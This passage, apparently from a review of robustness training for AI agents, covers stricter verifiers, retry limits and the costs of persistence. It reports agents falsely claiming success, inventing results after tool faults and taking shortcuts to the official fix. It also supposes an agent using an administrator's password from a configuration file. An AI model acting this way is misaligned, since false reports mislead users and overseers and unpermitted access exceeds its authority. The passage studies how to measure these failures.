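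The surge subsided after round 33. The researchers credit the penalty and three safeguards on how they collected attempts, one of which stopped any training attempt after four runtime errors. But the penalty and safeguards had been in place since the first round, including when the surge began, so without a comparison run the experiment doesn't show what ended it. The four-error limit may also have had a side effect. Test attempts had no such limit, so the agent could get into longer error loops than it had ever practised leaving, and 13 of its last 16 failures used all 150 calls.

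The results come from a single training run, and 84% is slightly too high because the researchers picked the reported checkpoint by its score on the 100 test positions. Even so, a developer who had logged only success would have found the problem several rounds late.

### Exchanging slow programs for wrong ones

Moved failures are easiest to spot when overall success stays the same. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming-contest problems, which require correct answers within time and memory limits. The models in each comparison started from the same fine-tuned version and trained on the same problems, and only the tests used to compute the reward differed. The loosest set had only inputs shorter than 100 characters, which a slow program can handle, and the strictest included every test.

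A stricter verifier can change how an agent fails without making it fail less. On hard problems, models trained with stricter tests wrote fewer programs that ran out of time or memory and more that gave wrong answers or crashed, while the share of solved problems stayed nearly the same. The pattern held for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, across random seeds, and for an agent that could use a command line for up to 72 turns. The models were trained separately, so this compares rewards, not one agent before and after training.

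The two kinds of failure can have very different consequences. Users can see that a program has run out of time, but they may not notice that it has returned a wrong answer. A developer would need to know which failure matters more to users before calling the strict model an improvement.

The labels also need checking, because a program that times out may contain a bug that the test never reached. Zheng and colleagues reran the timed-out programs with 100 times as much time and had a language model judge those that still didn't finish. For the command-line agent, the number of programs that hit a limit fell from 139 with the loosest tests to 69 with the strictest. About 28 of the 139 and 22 of the 69 contained bugs, so the number of correct but slow programs fell from about 111 to 47. The trade-off between the two failure types remained after this correction.

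A model's average score can stay steady while the problems it solves change. The researchers mixed the parameters of a loosely and a strictly trained model in different proportions, and also extrapolated beyond both. About 24% of the hard problems were solved by every mixture, 29% by none and 47% by only some. Some of this variation must be luck, since the researchers drew only ten programs per problem. But luck can't explain all of it, because neighbouring mixtures shared more than 80% of their solved problems and the most distant ones only about 55%. An update that left the average unchanged could therefore break some of the jobs a company relied on the model for.

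### When persistence becomes a cost

Much of the training described so far makes agents keep going, and most of the tests reward this. In the runtime-error tests, a model gets full credit for repeating its original correct call, whatever the error was. One of the six errors is for invalid or expired login details. With a real tool, repeating the call after that error would be useless, and the agent should get new details or tell the user instead.

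How long an agent should keep retrying depends on how likely the fault is to clear. Suppose 20% of faults are permanent and each retry fixes a temporary fault 70% of the time.

| Retries that have already failed | Chance that the fault is permanent | Chance that the next retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 56% |
| 1 | 45% | 38% |
| 2 | 74% | 19% |
| 3 | 90% | 7% |

One or two retries make sense here, but a fourth is nearly always wasted. A test that allows only one retry can't distinguish an agent that knows when to stop from one that never stops. The command-line agent described earlier, which was trained for hundreds of turns, worked for 164 to 473 turns on each of six tasks without solving any. To detect pointless retries, a developer can count calls that repeat a failed call unchanged, and record how many turns failed attempts use before and after training.

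Wrong actions can do more harm than wasted turns. ToolRL's abandoned tests often ended with a message that the tool seemed to have failed and that the user should try again later. The wrong calls typically repeated the same tool with slightly changed arguments. Both count as failures in the score, but the message changes nothing, while a call with a changed argument could cancel the wrong booking. If a success is worth 1 and an abandoned test 0, ToolRL-DR's 106 extra successes outweigh its 34 extra wrong calls only if the penalty for a wrong call is less than about 3. That penalty is close to 0 for looking up the capital of Brazil but could be far higher for a payment.

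A pass/fail reward has the same gap. It gives 0 to an honest report of failure, a false claim of success and a harmful action, so any action with some chance of success scores better on average than stopping. If a wrong action did as much harm as a success did good, the agent should act only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong action did three times as much harm, the threshold would be 75%. A developer could set this threshold by penalizing wrong actions, but penalties can also discourage useful trial and error, as they did for the database agent in the previous section.

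Persistence could also lead agents to falsely report completion, especially agents that already invent results after tool faults. The developer can measure this by comparing the agent's claim at the end of each attempt with the state of the environment. Suppose that, before training, the agent succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts and falsely claims success in 10 more. After training, it succeeds in 70 and falsely claims success in 15. Single-attempt success has risen by 20 points, but the agent's claims of success are no more reliable, with 82% true compared with 83% before.

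Most seriously, an agent might get past an obstacle by doing something nobody permitted. If a refused login blocks the booking agent, it might find an administrator's password in a configuration file and use it, which an agent that gave up would not do. Agents do take unintended routes. For example, the software agent found the official fix or another shortcut in 19 of 60 attempts. But none of the robustness experiments compared such behaviour before and after training, so they don't show that training agents to persist causes it.

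Testing whether an agent oversteps its permissions requires tasks in which the only quick way forward is forbidden, and a record of whether the agent took it. The record has to cover successful attempts, because a forbidden action may be the reason an attempt succeeded. The test also requires many attempts. If an agent oversteps its permissions in none of 300 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. If training had doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, a developer would need about 2,300 attempts with each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.
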